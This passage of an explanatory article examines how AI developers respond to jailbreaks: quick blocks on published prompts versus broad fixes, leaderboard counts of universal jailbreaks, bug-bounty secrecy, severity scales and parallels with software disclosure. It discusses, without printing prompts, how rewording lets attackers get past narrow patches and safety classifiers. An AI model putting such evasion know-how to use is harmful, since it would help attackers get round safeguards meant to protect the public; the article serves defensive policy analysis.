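Some of those people may be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such a group would lose some of its access if the prompts it teaches stopped working, though members who had learned the technique could reword them.

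A quick patch also gives the developer time to work on a better fix. If attackers were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banking systems, it would be irresponsible to leave the prompt working during months of tests. Anthropic has promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, which includes attacks like these, and it is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

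A blocked prompt can also help the developer's other defences, because an attempt to use a known jailbreak is a reason to check the account's other messages. If those show repeated requests for help with malware, the developer can suspend the account before the user finds a prompt that works. A match with the known jailbreak is not enough for a ban, however, because a journalist checking the patch would send the same text.

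### When attackers can easily switch

How much a patch hinders attackers depends on how many other jailbreaks they can find. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives figures for a rough estimate. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of published techniques on each model. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

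On Grok 4.5, 63 of the combinations qualified, so someone trying them at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find one (1,000 ÷ 63). If the developer blocked only ten of the 63, the average would rise to about 19. If it instead repaired a weakness that half of them relied on, the average would rise to about 32. Blocking individual combinations would slow skilled attackers even less, because 500 further attacks assembled with expert guidance produced another 385 universal jailbreaks.

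The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200. If someone published a universal jailbreak for either model, it might be the only one available to most people, and blocking it would make a large difference. Quick patches therefore hinder attackers most when a broad defence has already made jailbreaks scarce. Without such a defence, they mainly inconvenience people who copy prompts without changing them.

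A surface patch also makes the published prompt useless as a public test for the weakness. The prompt stops working even if the weakness remains, so people who have no variants to try may conclude that the developer has fixed the problem. Published collections of test prompts become unreliable in the same way once developers train on them.

Independent testers can reduce this problem by keeping their prompts secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. However, the published figure is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, and real attackers can try again.

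The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. It also takes harmless requests into account, so a developer should gain little by making its model refuse everything. The developer might still gain by training the model on the common techniques.

### Bounties, secrecy and legal risk

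A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so a company can learn of them before the public does. Anthropic has one for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, and it also wants people to use the programme to report jailbreaks that are already public. When Anthropic announced an earlier, invitation-only version, it said that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got answers to a defined number of specific harmful questions. In a later round, Anthropic asked researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released. That gives the company a chance to repair a weakness while there is no public prompt to block and no journalist waiting for a result.

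These terms direct researchers towards jailbreaks that unlock many questions, but such a jailbreak may have few variants. If one long prompt unlocked every question on the list but stopped working when anyone changed a sentence, a narrow block would be enough. A technique that worked in hundreds of forms but unlocked only one question would need a broader fix, yet it would not meet the definition of a universal jailbreak.

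OpenAI also has a bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The person who found a jailbreak is often best placed to test the repair, because they know which variants worked before. Under these agreements, they could find that most variants still work and be barred from telling anyone outside the company.

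Some secrecy is necessary, since a working prompt for weapons advice is dangerous until the developer blocks it. The article proposes that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. It also recommends exceptions allowing researchers to warn governments and other affected companies.

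Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention, because the risk from weapons advice seems no smaller.

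Three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Users of Google's chatbot can mark an answer as unsafe, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found no way to describe the method that had produced it. Such a report gives the developer one bad answer but little information about the technique, so it is more likely to lead to a narrow fix.

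Researchers who test a chatbot without permission also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the developer's usage rules. Companies sometimes promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but this protection, known as safe harbour, may not apply if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. Checking a repair means sending the forbidden requests again, which breaks the rules a second time.

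Researchers have traditionally given software companies a few months' notice before publishing a flaw, as Nasr and colleagues did with OpenAI. Such deadlines encourage developers to act, but a developer can meet one by blocking only the exact prompt the researchers reported, without making a broader repair.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, coordinate repairs and publish statistics for each model, including how long jailbreaks take to fix. If companies competed only on repair time, the quickest patch would look best, so the organisation would also have to publish how many held-out variants still worked afterwards. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" to judge the risk. They could try the same variants again after the repair,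 along with some new ones.

### How the industry grades jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It was working on them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early July post turned them into a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
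|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model gives expert-level help that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs great skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

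Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of the other criteria. The company may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that one of its aims is to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It has four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Ferreira, the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. He notes that Anthropic is a founding member, but he could not confirm that it helped write the document.

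Neither scale measures how much a repair covers. The breadth criterion comes closest, but it counts the harmful tasks a technique makes possible, not the prompts that use the technique. The discoverability criterion may even encourage quick patches, because a published jailbreak gets the highest score and a developer may treat blocking the published text as urgent.

Anthropic could use the scale to judge a fix by scoring the technique again afterwards, though its draft does not call for this. If changing a few words made the jailbreak work again, the scores should hardly change, because the technique would be almost as easy to find and use as before. A broader fix would lower them, because an attacker would need more skill and more attempts to find a working version.

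Under one provision, Anthropic may raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. But this depends on whether there is a "near-term mitigation", and a developer might count a block on the published prompt as one. The weakness would then seem less urgent because the developer could hide it.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do with the jailbreak that led to the export controls, so the scale would have put the capability gain close to zero. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier within weeks and accepted more false alarms for programmers. A severity scale can help a company decide what to fix first, but only if governments and the public accept its results.

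### The comparison with ordinary software

Many proposals for better reporting come from software security. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of flaws, arranged repairs among the affected companies and then published notices. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems into the same process.

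The comparison fails in several ways. A language model has no single faulty line to correct. CNAS explains that a model also learns only an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, and that better training data can make the boundary more accurate but never perfect. The owner of the website that ran visitors' text as database commands can sometimes show that the corrected code no longer does so, whatever a visitor types, but a chatbot developer can only test many prompts and estimate how often they still work.

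A thorough repair to the website also doesn't have to turn away any legitimate visitors. With a chatbot, the line between harmful and harmless requests is uncertain, so a repair that covers more attacks usually risks refusing more honest users. This gives chatbot developers, unlike the website's owner, a reason to prefer narrow patches. It also makes it unfair to judge their repairs only by the attacks they stop.

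Outsiders can often check a software patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Attackers do this too, and Anthropic notes that they can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a patch. The classifiers that protect a commercial chatbot stay on the company's servers, where neither group can inspect them. That makes it harder for attackers to see what the developer missed, but it also means honest testers have to rely on sending repeated prompts.

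The one advantage chatbot companies have over other software companies is that they can deploy fixes faster. Software companies have to wait for customers to install an update, which is one reason to keep a flaw secret for months. A company that runs its own chatbot can change the safeguards for every user at once. It could reasonably accept a deadline of a few days to block a dangerous prompt, and a later deadline to show how well the repair works on unseen variants.
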